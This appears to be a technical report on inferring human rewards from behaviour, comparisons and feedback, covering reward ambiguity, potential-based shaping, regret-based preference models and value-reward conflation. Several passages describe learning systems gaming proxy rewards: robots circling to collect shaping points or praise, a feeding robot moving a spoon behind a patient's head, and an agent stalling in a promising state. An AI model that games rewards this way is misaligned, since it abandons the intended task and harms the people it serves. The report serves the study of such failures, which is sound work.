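Suppose the designers of Alice's assistant decide that it should serve her basic rewards. The assistant can't observe those rewards directly, so it has to infer them, mostly from what she does. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed this problem in 1998, and researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning. It looks for a reward function that would make the observed behavior sensible, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for the best behavior.

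Copying Alice would be simpler than inferring her reward function, but copied behavior can stop working when circumstances change. Someone who has memorized a driver's turns can't find another way when a road closes unless they also know where the driver was going. Similarly, a reward function can guide behavior in new circumstances, as long as it is the right one.

### Many reward functions fit the same behavior

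Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions fit a given pattern of behavior. Suppose that the observer knows how the environment works, that the person always takes the best action, and that reward depends only on the current state. Every action available in that state then earns the same immediate reward, so the actions differ only in where they lead. The person's usual action is best if it leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as any alternative does:

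$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here *R* lists the reward of each state. P_π gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the person's usual actions, and P_a gives them under an alternative action *a*. The part after the first bracket is the value of each state if the person carries on as usual.

A reward of 0 everywhere fits any set of choices, because no other choice would earn more. If one reward function fits, so does any positive multiple of it, and the sum of two that fit also fits. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for choosing among them that favors small rewards and a wide margin between the person's action and the next best one.

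The rule can easily pick the wrong reward function. In the toothache example, the drill has a reward of −5, each day of toothache has a reward of −3, and going to the dentist beats skipping the visit by about 2.3. Someone who gets a reward of 5 for sitting in a dentist's chair and 0 for everything else would also go, and for them going would beat skipping by 5. The rule picks this second reward function because its margin is larger. An assistant that accepted it would keep booking appointments after the tooth had healed.

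### A bonus that changes no decision

Some of this ambiguity has an exact form, which came out of a practical problem. Engineers often give a machine extra rewards to help it learn, and these can backfire. If a robot earns a point for every step toward its charger and loses nothing for stepping away, it can earn points forever by going in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the robot for changes in potential:

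$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see why this is safe, add up the bonuses along any path, discounting them as usual:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every later state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, provided that the potentials stay within some limit or the path ends in a state with a potential of 0. Only the starting state's potential remains, and the robot can't change where it started. Every course of action therefore gains or loses the same amount, so circling earns no more bonus than going straight to the charger.

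Such a bonus leaves the best policy and the ranking of all the others unchanged, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out. It can still greatly change how fast an agent learns, which is why engineers use these bonuses. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of bonus is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment.

The same proof is a problem for anyone trying to infer rewards from a person's behavior, because the potentials can be any numbers, and each choice of potentials gives another reward function that fits the behavior equally well.

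### How reward turns into advantage

One choice of potential is especially important here. Let the potential of each state be its optimal value, so that Φ = V\*. The new reward is r + γV\*(s') − V\*(s), which is also the formula for the reward prediction error of an agent whose forecasts are correct. Averaging over the states that might come next gives

$$\mathbb{E}[r + \gamma V^*(s')] - V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = A^*(s,a)$$

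An action's advantage is the total reward a person expects after taking it, minus the total they expected before choosing. A person who received advantages as rewards would make the same choices as a person who received the original rewards, so an observer who sees only the choices can't tell them apart. But the advantages already include everything the original person predicted about the consequences of each action.

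These predictions can go out of date. Suppose a person faces two doors. The left door leads straight to a goal worth 1, and the right door leads into a corridor that is one more step from the goal. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, going left returns 1 and going right returns 0.9, so the left door has an advantage of 0 and the right door has an advantage of −0.1.

Then builders swap the doors, so that the left one leads into the corridor. A machine that stores the advantages as fixed scores for "go left" and "go right" still goes left, for a return of 0.9 instead of 1. A machine that stores the potentials and recomputes the bonus from the state it reaches goes right, for a return of 1. The old values were 1 for both the start and the corridor, and the potential of the goal is 0 because the task ends there. Going left now scores 0 + 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 at the first step and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 at the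 second. Going right scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

| | Left, before | Right, before | Left, after the swap | Right, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return from the true reward | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Stored advantages | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Bonus recomputed from the next state | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

The recomputed bonus still works with out-of-date potentials, because potentials cancel along any path, whatever their values. A bonus that depends only on the state and the action no longer cancels once the action leads to a different state than before.

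The loss in this example is small, but it could be larger. If the builders had bricked up the left door instead, the stored advantages would be 0 for every attempt to walk through the bricks and −0.1 for using the right door, so the machine would walk into the wall forever.

The same thing can happen with the toothache. If an assistant had stored the advantages as the patient's likes and dislikes, it would still send the patient to the dentist after the pharmacist's drops had made skipping the visit the better choice.

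### What mistakes reveal

The choices of a person who never makes a mistake reveal little about how rewarding she finds each option. If she always takes the left door, an observer learns that the right door is worse but not how much worse. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe all the rewards consistent with such choices. The observer can assign any value to each state, then find rewards under which the person's actions achieve those values and all other actions achieve less.

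Occasional mistakes help, because people presumably make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. A common model, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of an action depend on its advantage:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta A^*(s,a)}$$

β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 10, someone facing the original doors goes left about 73% of the time. An observer who knows β can infer the advantage of −0.1 from that 73%. An observer who doesn't know β might equally conclude that β is 1 and the advantage is −1, which would describe a careless person to whom the difference matters a lot.

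So we can infer the size of an advantage from noisy choices, but not the reward behind it, since adding any potential-based bonus would lead to the same choices. Skalse and colleagues show that one other ambiguity remains. An action's rewards affect choices only through their average over the states it might lead to, so we can't infer the reward for reaching each state. While the left door leads to the goal, nobody walks through it into the corridor, so any reward for doing so fits the data. After the builders swap the doors, that arbitrary reward determines what the machine does. Skalse and colleagues prove that if reward may depend on the next state, the learned reward can be anything wherever an environment changes like this.

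The ambiguity often does no harm while the environment stays the same. An assistant that thinks Alice loves vegetables will cook her the right dinners for years, until something else offers the same health benefits. Its good record until then wouldn't show that it understood her. Machines that learn from comparisons of behavior can also do well on familiar cases for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned reward that agreed with 97.6% of new comparisons but encouraged a feeding robot to move the spoon behind the patient's head.

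### Recovering a reward that survives change

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tried to separate the reward from the potentials in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In adversarial methods, one part of the program, the discriminator, learns to distinguish an expert's actions from a learner's, while the learner is trained to make its actions harder to distinguish from the expert's. Fu and colleagues showed that if the discriminator scores each action without further restrictions, its scores end up equal to the expert's advantages. They call such a reward "entangled" because it depends on how the training environment works.

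Their remedy is to split the score into a reward *g* and a potential *h*:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

Because *g* depends only on the current state, it can't represent which action was right. *h* therefore has to account for the part of the score that comes from the expert's foresight. Under certain conditions, *g* then equals the true reward and *h* equals the optimal value, each up to a constant.

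They tested the method in two simulations where the environment changed after training. In one, a point had to reach a target in a maze, and they moved a wall to block the old route. In the other, a four-legged "ant" had learned to run, and they shrank and disabled its two front legs. Each score is an average over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Maze with a moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
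|---|---|---|
| Learn from the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Infer a reward from states alone | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Infer a reward from states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Reuse a policy that copied the expert | −29.9 | −58.8 |

With a reward that depended only on states, the point found the new route and the ant learned to turn around and crawl on its hind legs. A reward that also depended on actions did about as badly as copying, because it mostly encouraged the old movements. Restricting the reward to states wasn't enough by itself. A rival method with the same restriction, which scored whole paths instead of single steps, got −41.8 in the maze.

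The proof makes the demanding assumptions that the true reward depends only on the state, that each action has one certain result, and that the expert chooses nearly optimally, with a particular kind of noise. Human rewards may well depend on actions, because effort can be unpleasant whatever it achieves. Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when the task stays the same. On a standard running task, the method scored 892 with a reward that depended only on states and 1,840 with one that could also depend on actions.

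A chain of links must also join all the states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. The two-door example does not meet this condition because no state leads back to the start. A reward of 1 for the goal makes the left door better by 0.1, but so does a reward of −0.1 for the corridor. Someone who wants the goal and someone who only dislikes corridors would therefore make the same choices and the same mistakes.

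Adding the option of standing still would fix this. The person who dislikes corridors would be as happy to stand still as to go left, while the person who wants the goal would lose 0.1 by waiting. The observer needs to see what people do when they can avoid both the means and the end.

Another remedy is to watch the same person in different circumstances. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that if people's choices are noisy in a suitable way, demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can identify the reward. If a person goes left before the builders swap the doors and right afterward, a fixed liking for the left door no longer explains her behavior. Demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors can also work, because the bonus γΦ(s') − Φ(s) contains γ, so a bonus that changes no choices at one discount factor may change them at another. Nobody can set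 Alice's discount factor, but her circumstances change often, so the first method is more practical.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) turn this into a procedure. A machine acts for a person in one task after another, and whenever its behavior surprises her, she demonstrates what she would have done. The aim is to keep the number of surprises small. Because the person has to put up with the machine's mistakes, the procedure is better suited to cooking dinner than to making medical decisions.

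### When the person is wrong about the world

Now suppose nobody tells the person about the swap, and she goes left as usual. An observer who assumes she knows about it has to conclude that passing through the corridor gives her a reward of more than 0.1. But her rewards haven't changed, and she goes left because she still believes the doors lead where they did before.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He might want anchovies, or he might want tuna and think the can contains tuna. If an observer already knows that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake becomes more likely.

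How strongly Ben's choice of anchovies suggests that he wants them depends on how often people misread cans. Say the observer starts out 95% sure that Ben wants tuna and 5% sure that he wants anchovies. If people who want tuna pick up anchovies by mistake 2% of the time, Ben's choice raises the chance that he wants anchovies to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.019), or about 72%. If they do so 20% of the time, the chance rises to only about 21%. The observer can't work out which error rate is right from Ben's choice alone.

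De Font-Reaulx thinks that beliefs also offer a way forward, because they connect a person's values to one another. Miriam wants a flu vaccine because she wants to avoid the flu and believes that the vaccine will help. He writes the value of an outcome *o* as its own reward plus the difference it makes to other outcomes:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Suppose the flu is worth −10 to Miriam, staying well is worth 0, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 8%. The vaccine then raises her expected outcome from −2 to −0.8, an impact of 1.2. If the injection itself is worth −0.2, being vaccinated has a value of 1. An observer who mistook this value for a reward would think Miriam enjoys injections, and would recommend another even if she were already immune.

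An AI that understood these connections could also predict values it had never seen anyone act on. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens things nearly everybody cares about, such as health.

He concludes that inverse reinforcement learning, strictly speaking, finds people's preferences and not their reward functions. That is too strong a claim about every such method. An algorithm with a good model of Miriam's planning would allow for the possibility that she dislikes flu, as well as the possibility that she likes injections. But her choice fits both explanations, and the formula doesn't separate them, because a value of 1 could come entirely from *r* or mostly from the impact.

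Miriam's other habits could help show what motivates her. If she also washes her hands often and avoids colleagues who cough, a dislike of flu would explain all these habits. Otherwise, we would have to assume that she likes each one for its own sake. But the connection between a choice and a reward isn't always rational. The cocaine users who kept pressing a button they called worthless weren't acting on a belief that it would bring them something good.

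### If nothing is known about how people choose

Explaining Miriam's choices by one dislike rather than several unrelated tastes works only if she acts sensibly on her beliefs. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn about a person's preferences without assuming this. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns rewards into behavior and includes all the person's foresight and biases. The observer sees only the behavior, π, and looks for a planner and reward function for which p(R) = π.

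Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because some planner will turn it into the observed behavior. Here are four descriptions of Alice that fit everything she does:

| What Alice finds rewarding | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | She acts as she does whatever the rewards are |
| Whatever she is doing at the moment | She takes the highest immediate reward |
| Everything except what she is doing | She takes the lowest immediate reward |
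| The exact opposite of her real rewards | She plans as the real Alice does, but treats rewards as penalties and penalties as rewards |

Assuming that Alice enjoys whatever she is doing is an extreme case of mistaking value for reward. A shortsighted person whose immediate rewards equaled the real Alice's advantages would also behave like her.

Watching Alice in more environments doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer can predict everything she does. Varied circumstances can reveal a reward function if we also assume, as Cao and colleagues do, that people tend to choose better actions. Without that assumption, no amount of behavior can reveal one, and whatever an AI does, some reward function that fits the behavior would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

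Scientists usually deal with such cases by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Any pair that fits Alice's behavior can generate it, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior alone. The first three descriptions in the table are barely longer than that, since each adds a simple instruction to a record of what she does. The description of the reversed Alice is only two minus signs longer than that of the real one.

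A realistic description would need much more detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include the size of every such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, because nobody has written down a correct planner and measured it. Their results also depend on the programming language. In a sufficiently odd language, the true description could be the shortest, but choosing such a language would require already knowing the true description.

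They don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. For *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, Collette, Pauli and colleagues had volunteers watch artificial players choose among slot machines that dispensed different foods. The results suggest that the volunteers worked out what each player valued instead of just copying its choices. These players mostly chose sensibly, though, so the experiment doesn't show how well people infer values when the person they are watching is confused.

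Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable choice. Researchers have built various such assumptions into their methods. Ramachandran and Amir start with probabilities for different reward functions and update them as they watch an expert act. Owain Evans and colleagues infer particular biases, such as shortsighted planning, together with the person's preferences. If a method treats all errors as random noise, a mistake someone keeps making will look like a preference.

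Even a weak assumption, such as that Alice usually tries to avoid pain, lets an assistant rule out the reversed Alice immediately. It is harder to find an assumption that distinguishes an Alice who likes vegetables from one who cares about her health, because both are reasonable people. Asking her would often settle the question, provided she says what she enjoys and not what she thinks is good for her.

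## What people express when they rate or compare behaviour

Few people could put a number on how much they enjoy vegetables. It is easier to say which of two things is better, so engineers often show people two short clips of a machine's behavior and ask them to choose. This is a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized in 2017. Companies train chatbots in much the same way, by asking people to compare two answers to the same question.

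A short clip of a machine's behaviour usually stops before the machine has finished what it was doing. To learn rewards from people's choices, an engineer has to assume how people score unfinished behaviour, including whether they count what they expect to happen next.

### From choices to probabilities

Suppose a person gives each clip, σ, a score f(σ). She usually picks the clip with the higher score, but is more likely to slip when the scores are close. The standard formula for this is a logistic function:

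$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f(\sigma_1) - f(\sigma_2))}}$$

If the two clips have equal scores, she picks each one half the time. If the first clip scores 1 point higher, she picks it 73% of the time, and if it scores 4 points higher, 98% of the time. This is Boltzmann rationality again, applied to clips instead of single actions.

The learning program has people's answers but not the scores behind them. It searches for the reward function that makes those answers most probable, given an assumed rule for turning rewards into scores. If that rule is wrong, the program can learn the wrong rewards even from unlimited data.

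### Three ways to score a clip

Take a clip that starts in state s₀ and ends n steps later in state sₙ, and ignore discounting. Nearly all work on RLHF assumes that people score it by its partial return, which is the sum of the rewards inside it:

$$f_{\text{partial}}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose regret instead. Regret measures how far the behavior falls short of the best possible behavior, so it is the negative of the summed advantages:

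$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = -\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} A^*(s_t, a_t)$$

People favor the clip with less regret, so the score f is minus the regret. If every action has one certain result, each step's regret is V\*(sₜ) − rₜ − V\*(sₜ₊₁). The values in the middle of the clip cancel when we add up the steps, which leaves

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big)$$

The third rule is bootstrapped return, which adds the value of the final state to the rewards in the clip:

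$$f_{\text{boot}}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V(s_n)$$

V has no star here because it is the person's own estimate, which may be wrong. Marklund and Van Roy proposed this rule in 2024 and proved that under certain conditions it lets a machine recover a person's goals even if her beliefs are mistaken.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes until it reaches a goal. Two clips each start five steps from the goal and last two steps, so the robot doesn't reach the goal in either. In one it walks toward the goal, and in the other it walks away. Assume the person comparing the clips estimates values correctly.

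| Rule | Toward the goal | Away from the goal | Chance of choosing "toward" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| Regret (lower is better) | 0 | 4 | 98% |
| Bootstrapped return | −2 − 3 = −5 | −2 − 7 = −9 | 98% |

Both robots have lost 2 points, so a person who counts only the rewards in the clips has no reason to prefer either. But one robot has three steps left and the other has seven. If most people choose "toward", a machine that assumes partial return will assign a higher reward to the two steps in that clip.

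Partial return can favor the worse clip. Knox and colleagues describe one clip in which a car speeds toward a brick wall, ending just before the crash, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. If a crash loses 100 points and a scrape loses 5, the first clip has a partial return of 0 and the second has −5. Their bootstrapped returns are −100 and −5, which favors the second clip. Regret also favors the second clip, because its driver did as well as anyone could from that position.

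Regret and bootstrapped return differ when clips start in different places. Suppose two clips both end five steps from the goal, but one robot started seven steps away and approached, while the other started three steps away and retreated. The bootstrapped return is −7 for both. The regret is 0 for the robot that approached and 4 for the one that retreated, because it gave up a better position. In a later paper, Knox and colleagues present a similar pair and suspect that readers will prefer the robot that approached. If so, people care about how well the robot acted as well as the likely outcome.

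The rules can also rank clips differently when luck affects the result. Suppose a $2 lottery ticket has a one in a thousand chance of winning $1,000. A clip of somebody buying the winning ticket has a partial return of 998. Its bootstrapped return is also 998 higher than that of a clip in which nobody buys a ticket, if later prospects are the same in both. But buying the ticket has a regret of 1 whether it wins or loses, because it loses $1 on average. A person could reasonably prefer either clip, depending on whether she is judging the decision or the result.

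### What people chose in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested partial return and regret on people who already knew the rewards. They taught participants recruited online a game in which a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin adds $1, a roadblock costs another $1, reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep loses $50. The participants read instructions, drove the van, and each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who misunderstood the game or preferred to hit sheep, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

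They measured each rule's fit with a loss, which is lower when the rule gives a higher probability to the choices people made. They adjusted only the overall scale of the rewards, and tested each rule on answers they hadn't used for the adjustment.

| Rule | Loss |
|---|---|
| Every pair is a coin toss | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret fits better, but neither rule fits closely. A loss of 0.62 means the rule typically gives people's answers a probability of about 54%, and a loss of 0.57 means about 57%. Some of the error is unavoidable because people could also answer "same", and no rule of this kind can do better than a coin toss on a tie.

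A second analysis shows more directly that people looked beyond the clip. The researchers compared pairs with the same difference in partial return, so the rewards inside the clips couldn't explain why people's answers varied between pairs. People still tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, with a correlation of at least 0.3. But this analysis combines the values of the first and last states into one number, so it can't show whether people judged the van's decisions or just where it ended up. The main comparison also left out bootstrapped return, so the results are good evidence that value affects people's choices, but weaker evidence for regret in particular.

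The choice of rule also affected what a machine learned. Both rules led to nearly optimal driving when the machine learned from all the answers. When the researchers split the answers into small sets of about 18 to 90, the regret rule led to nearly optimal driving more often, even though they had collected some of the answers only to help the partial return rule. Without those answers, partial return did worse than driving at random.

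The researchers could compare the rules because they had set the rewards themselves. For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about preferences that people bring with them. The participants were applying a fixed list of rewards to a small grid, and somebody comparing two dinners or two careers has no such list.

### What the person has to know

The regret rule assumes that people can recognize the best behavior when they see it. Knox and colleagues chose a game in which bad driving is easy to spot but the best route is usually hard to work out, so their participants must sometimes have failed to recognize the best route. The regret rule still did better than partial return, which suggests that it can tolerate some mistakes.

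Larger mistakes in a person's judgement can mislead a machine about what she wants. Suppose a beginner watches a clip of a chess player giving up a queen to force checkmate four moves later. The sacrifice has a regret of 0, but the beginner thinks it is a blunder and prefers a clip in which the player keeps the queen. A machine that assumes she judges by true regret may conclude that she cares about queens for their own sake. Bootstrapped return offers the more natural explanation that she wants the player to win but underestimates the first clip's final position. The machine would then have to work out what she believes about chess as well as what she wants.

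Showing people whole episodes instead of short clips can reduce these problems. No reward follows the end of an episode, so its final value is 0 and bootstrapped return equals partial return. If both episodes also start in the same state and luck plays no part, regret ranks them in the same order too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses the standard logistic formula but compares full trajectories, partly to limit the harm from a wrong model of people's choices. This is practical for a short driving task, but not for Alice's choice of dinner, where a full episode could cover the next thirty years.

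People may also use different rules for different questions. In the slides for his talk *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, Knox words the choice between clips as "Which shows better behavior?" That wording invites people to judge decisions, which favors regret. If the question were which result they would rather have, more of them might choose the winning lottery ticket. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can answer either way, and that training or the design of the screen can influence which way they choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) applies this idea by training people to follow a chosen model. If the rule depends so much on the question, it partly reflects the survey as well as the person.

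### Praise and punishment as messages

People can also rate one action at a time, by praising or scolding a machine as it learns. Early studies found that trainers were thinking ahead when they did this, even though it looks more like giving the machine rewards. In the 2000s, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had people use positive and negative rewards to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. People used the rewards to comment on what the robot had just done and to guide what it did next, for example by rewarding an object it hadn't yet picked up.

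W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone designed a learning method, TAMER, because they reasoned that a trainer who approves of an action has already considered its consequences. A TAMER agent predicts how much the trainer will approve of each action and picks the one with the highest predicted approval, without adding up the approval it might get later. In this report's terms, it treats feedback as a judgment of an action's value, because treating it as reward would count the action's later consequences twice.

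*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested what trainers mean by their feedback. The test uses the same kind of loop that lets a badly designed robot earn points forever by circling near its charger. Participants trained virtual dogs on a three-by-three grid. A path led up the left side and along the top to a house, and the other four squares were a garden the dogs had to avoid. Each of 39 participants saw 24 different dogs take one step each and responded on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding, nothing and praise in between.

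The participants gave net positive feedback for walking in circles, which they should have avoided if they thought of treats and praise as rewards for the dog to collect. A dog that went along part of the path, cut back through the garden and returned to the start would have received an average of +1.20 per lap, and the total for this loop was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. Most of them also understood what a dog that collects rewards would like, since 35 said that a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing at all.

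Ho and colleagues conclude that people use feedback to tell the learner whether an action was correct. A dog that takes "good dog" to mean "that was the right step" will find the house, but one that only wants to hear the praise may never go in.

This feedback resembles advantage because it judges whether a step was the right one, but the scores differ. An advantage is never above zero, so a dog that collected advantages could at best total zero on a loop. The participants gave correct steps a positive score instead of 0, which lets the dog gain points by going around the loop. If Alice praises her assistant for serving vegetables, the assistant may be wrong to conclude that she enjoyed them, and also wrong to add up the praise. If it added up the praise, it might clear her plate and serve the vegetables again to get more praise.

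In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho and colleagues sorted the same 39 people by their pattern of feedback. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, but 16 praised a dog for being on the path even if it was walking away from the house. These 16 may have been teaching the task in stages, starting with "stay on the path", but their scores look more like a reward for each state. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people don't set incentives carefully than that they all judge actions.

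The 2019 paper also tested several other explanations. One was that people treat praise as a message but a biscuit as a real reward. In a version with 80 participants, half could use only physical responses, such as shocks and biscuits, and half only scolding and praise. The results were nearly the same, with 36 of 40 people in the physical group and 35 of 40 in the verbal group creating a loop with a positive total reward. Another explanation was that people start with generous praise and withdraw it once the dog has learned, which was partly true. After a dog had performed perfectly for seven days in a row, the average total for the long loop was no longer clearly above zero, although people still rewarded the individual steps along the path.

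In the last set of experiments, the learners actually responded to the feedback. Each of three versions had 180 participants, who trained either a program that treated feedback as a message or one designed to collect as much of it as possible. People could teach both kinds to stay on the path, but were much more successful at getting the first kind to finish the task. The second kind often stayed outside collecting praise. People didn't respond by cutting the rewards for steps along the way. Programs that were better at maximizing reward tended to be harder to train. The same pattern appeared when the learner was a virtual four-year-old instead of a dog.

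Related research suggests that people think of real punishment in a similar way. Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that communicates something to work equally well whether or not it imposes a loss on the offender. Mott and Solomon (2025) found that people think different punishments send different messages, and that what the recipient believes about the punishment matters more than which kind it actually was.

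A machine that interprets feedback as a message still has to learn what each trainer means by it. Trainers differ even in what they mean by giving no feedback, which may signal approval from one trainer and disapproval from another. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed algorithms that learn these differences.

These experiments all concern teaching, where people give feedback to change what the learner does. But a diner who gives a restaurant four stars may only be reporting how much she enjoyed the meal. The same rating could be close to a reward or to a judgment of an action, depending on the setting.

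### When people step in

People who supervise a robot also reveal something through the timing of their interruptions. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analyzed 876 corrections by 120 people who watched a robot arm pick up and place objects. They could pause the arm at any moment and show it a better movement.

When a person interrupts a robot to correct its movement, most earlier methods learn from the correction and largely ignore what happened before the interruption. Wang turned both into comparisons. The corrected movement should be better than the one the robot had planned, and the moments before the interruption should show a change in how the person rated the robot. One hypothesis was that the rating falls steadily until the person steps in. Another, inspired by the peak-end rule, was that it rises to a peak and then drops. A small neural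 network learned a score for each moment under each hypothesis, and a second network used the recent scores to predict how soon the person would intervene.

| What the scores assume | Average error in predicting the intervention |
|---|---|
| The rating falls steadily before the pause | 0.94 seconds |
| The rating rises, then falls | 1.11 seconds |
| The corrected movement is better at each moment | 1.18 seconds |

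Steadily falling scores gave the best forecasts. Shuffling them made the forecasts worse, so the direction of change mattered as well as the level. Comparing the corrected movement with the planned one worked better for inferring where the person wanted the object to go. Combining both kinds of evidence worked well on both tasks, including for people whose corrections the networks hadn't been trained on.

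Wang calls the learned score a value function, but also describes it as an approximation of the person's "latent reward". The timing of a correction fits either description. Someone who stops the arm as it heads for the wrong place is probably acting on a forecast, since nothing bad has happened yet. Someone who stops it because its jerky movements make them nervous may be reacting to something unpleasant at that moment. In both cases the score would fall before the person stopped the arm. An experimenter could distinguish the two by truthfully telling people that the arm will correct its own course in two seconds. People worried only about where the object would end up should then wait, while people who disliked the jerky movement would still have a reason to stop it.

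## What happens when a machine treats value as reward

When people rate a machine's behavior, they partly rate what they expect to happen next. A machine that treats those ratings as rewards therefore earns something just for reaching a promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that in some environments this makes the machine stop halfway and stay there, even if only a little value is mixed in with the reward. Rewarding promising positions might still seem harmless or even helpful, because it encourages the machine to take the route a person would take.

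### The degree of conflation

Their tasks never end, and they judge a policy by its average reward per step. Without discounting, the total reward in such a task can grow forever. They therefore define value by how far each later reward is above or below the best achievable average, r̄, assuming that the agent behaves as well as possible:

$$V^*(s) = \lim_{\gamma \to 1} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \big(r(S_t) - \bar r\big) \,\Big|\, S_0 = s\Big]$$

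A proxy reward, r̂, conflates reward and value if some positive number *c*, some number *k* and some β above 0 and no higher than 1 satisfy

$$c\,\hat r(s) + k = (1-\beta)\,r(s) + \beta V^*(s)$$

Here β is the degree of conflation, and is unrelated to the β of Boltzmann rationality. A proxy with β = 0.1 is nine parts reward to one part value, and a proxy with β = 1 is the value function itself. The definition allows for *c* and *k* because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, doesn't change which policy has the highest average reward. In tasks that can end, adding a number to every reward can change which policy is best, and this causes a separate problem for learned rewards.

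### An example with three states

The example has a common state with a reward of 0, a middle state with a reward of −1, and a goal with a reward of *M*. In the common and middle states, the machine can stay or try to move on. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds only with probability ε. Moving on from the middle state always leads to the goal, and the goal always leads back to the common state.

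Let *M* be 20 and ε be 1/15. A machine that always tries to move on spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, one in the middle and one at the goal. Each round takes 17 steps and earns 19, so the average is 19/17, or about 1.12 per step, which is the best possible. The worst possible average is −1, which the machine gets by going to the middle state and staying there.

The values follow from this average. At the goal, the machine collects 20, which is 18.9 more than the average step earns, and then returns to the common state. In the middle state, it collects −1, which is 2.1 less than average, and then reaches the goal.

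| | Common state | Middle state | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Value, relative to the common state | 0 | 16.8 | 18.9 |

The middle state is unpleasant, but nearly as valuable as the goal because the goal is one step away. Mixing the two rows gives the proxy rewards:

$$\hat r(\text{middle}) = -1 + 17.8\beta, \qquad \hat r(\text{goal}) = 20 - 1.1\beta$$

Staying in the middle earns r̂(middle) at every step, while a full round earns r̂(middle) + r̂(goal) over 17 steps. Staying therefore earns more proxy reward when 16 times r̂(middle) is more than r̂(goal). Solving for β gives a threshold of about 0.126.

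| β | Proxy reward per step for staying in the middle | Proxy reward per step for going around | True reward per step of the policy the proxy favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 0.05 | −0.11 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.78 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| 0.15 | 1.66 | 1.26 | −1 |
| 1 | 16.8 | 2.10 | −1 |

Confusing value with reward does no damage at β = 0.10, but at β = 0.15 it produces the worst possible behavior. The change is sudden because a policy's average reward depends only on how it divides its time among the three states. Every division is a blend of three extremes: always in the common state, always in the middle, or always going around. One of the extremes is always at least as good as any blend, so the best policy jumps from one extreme to another as β changes.

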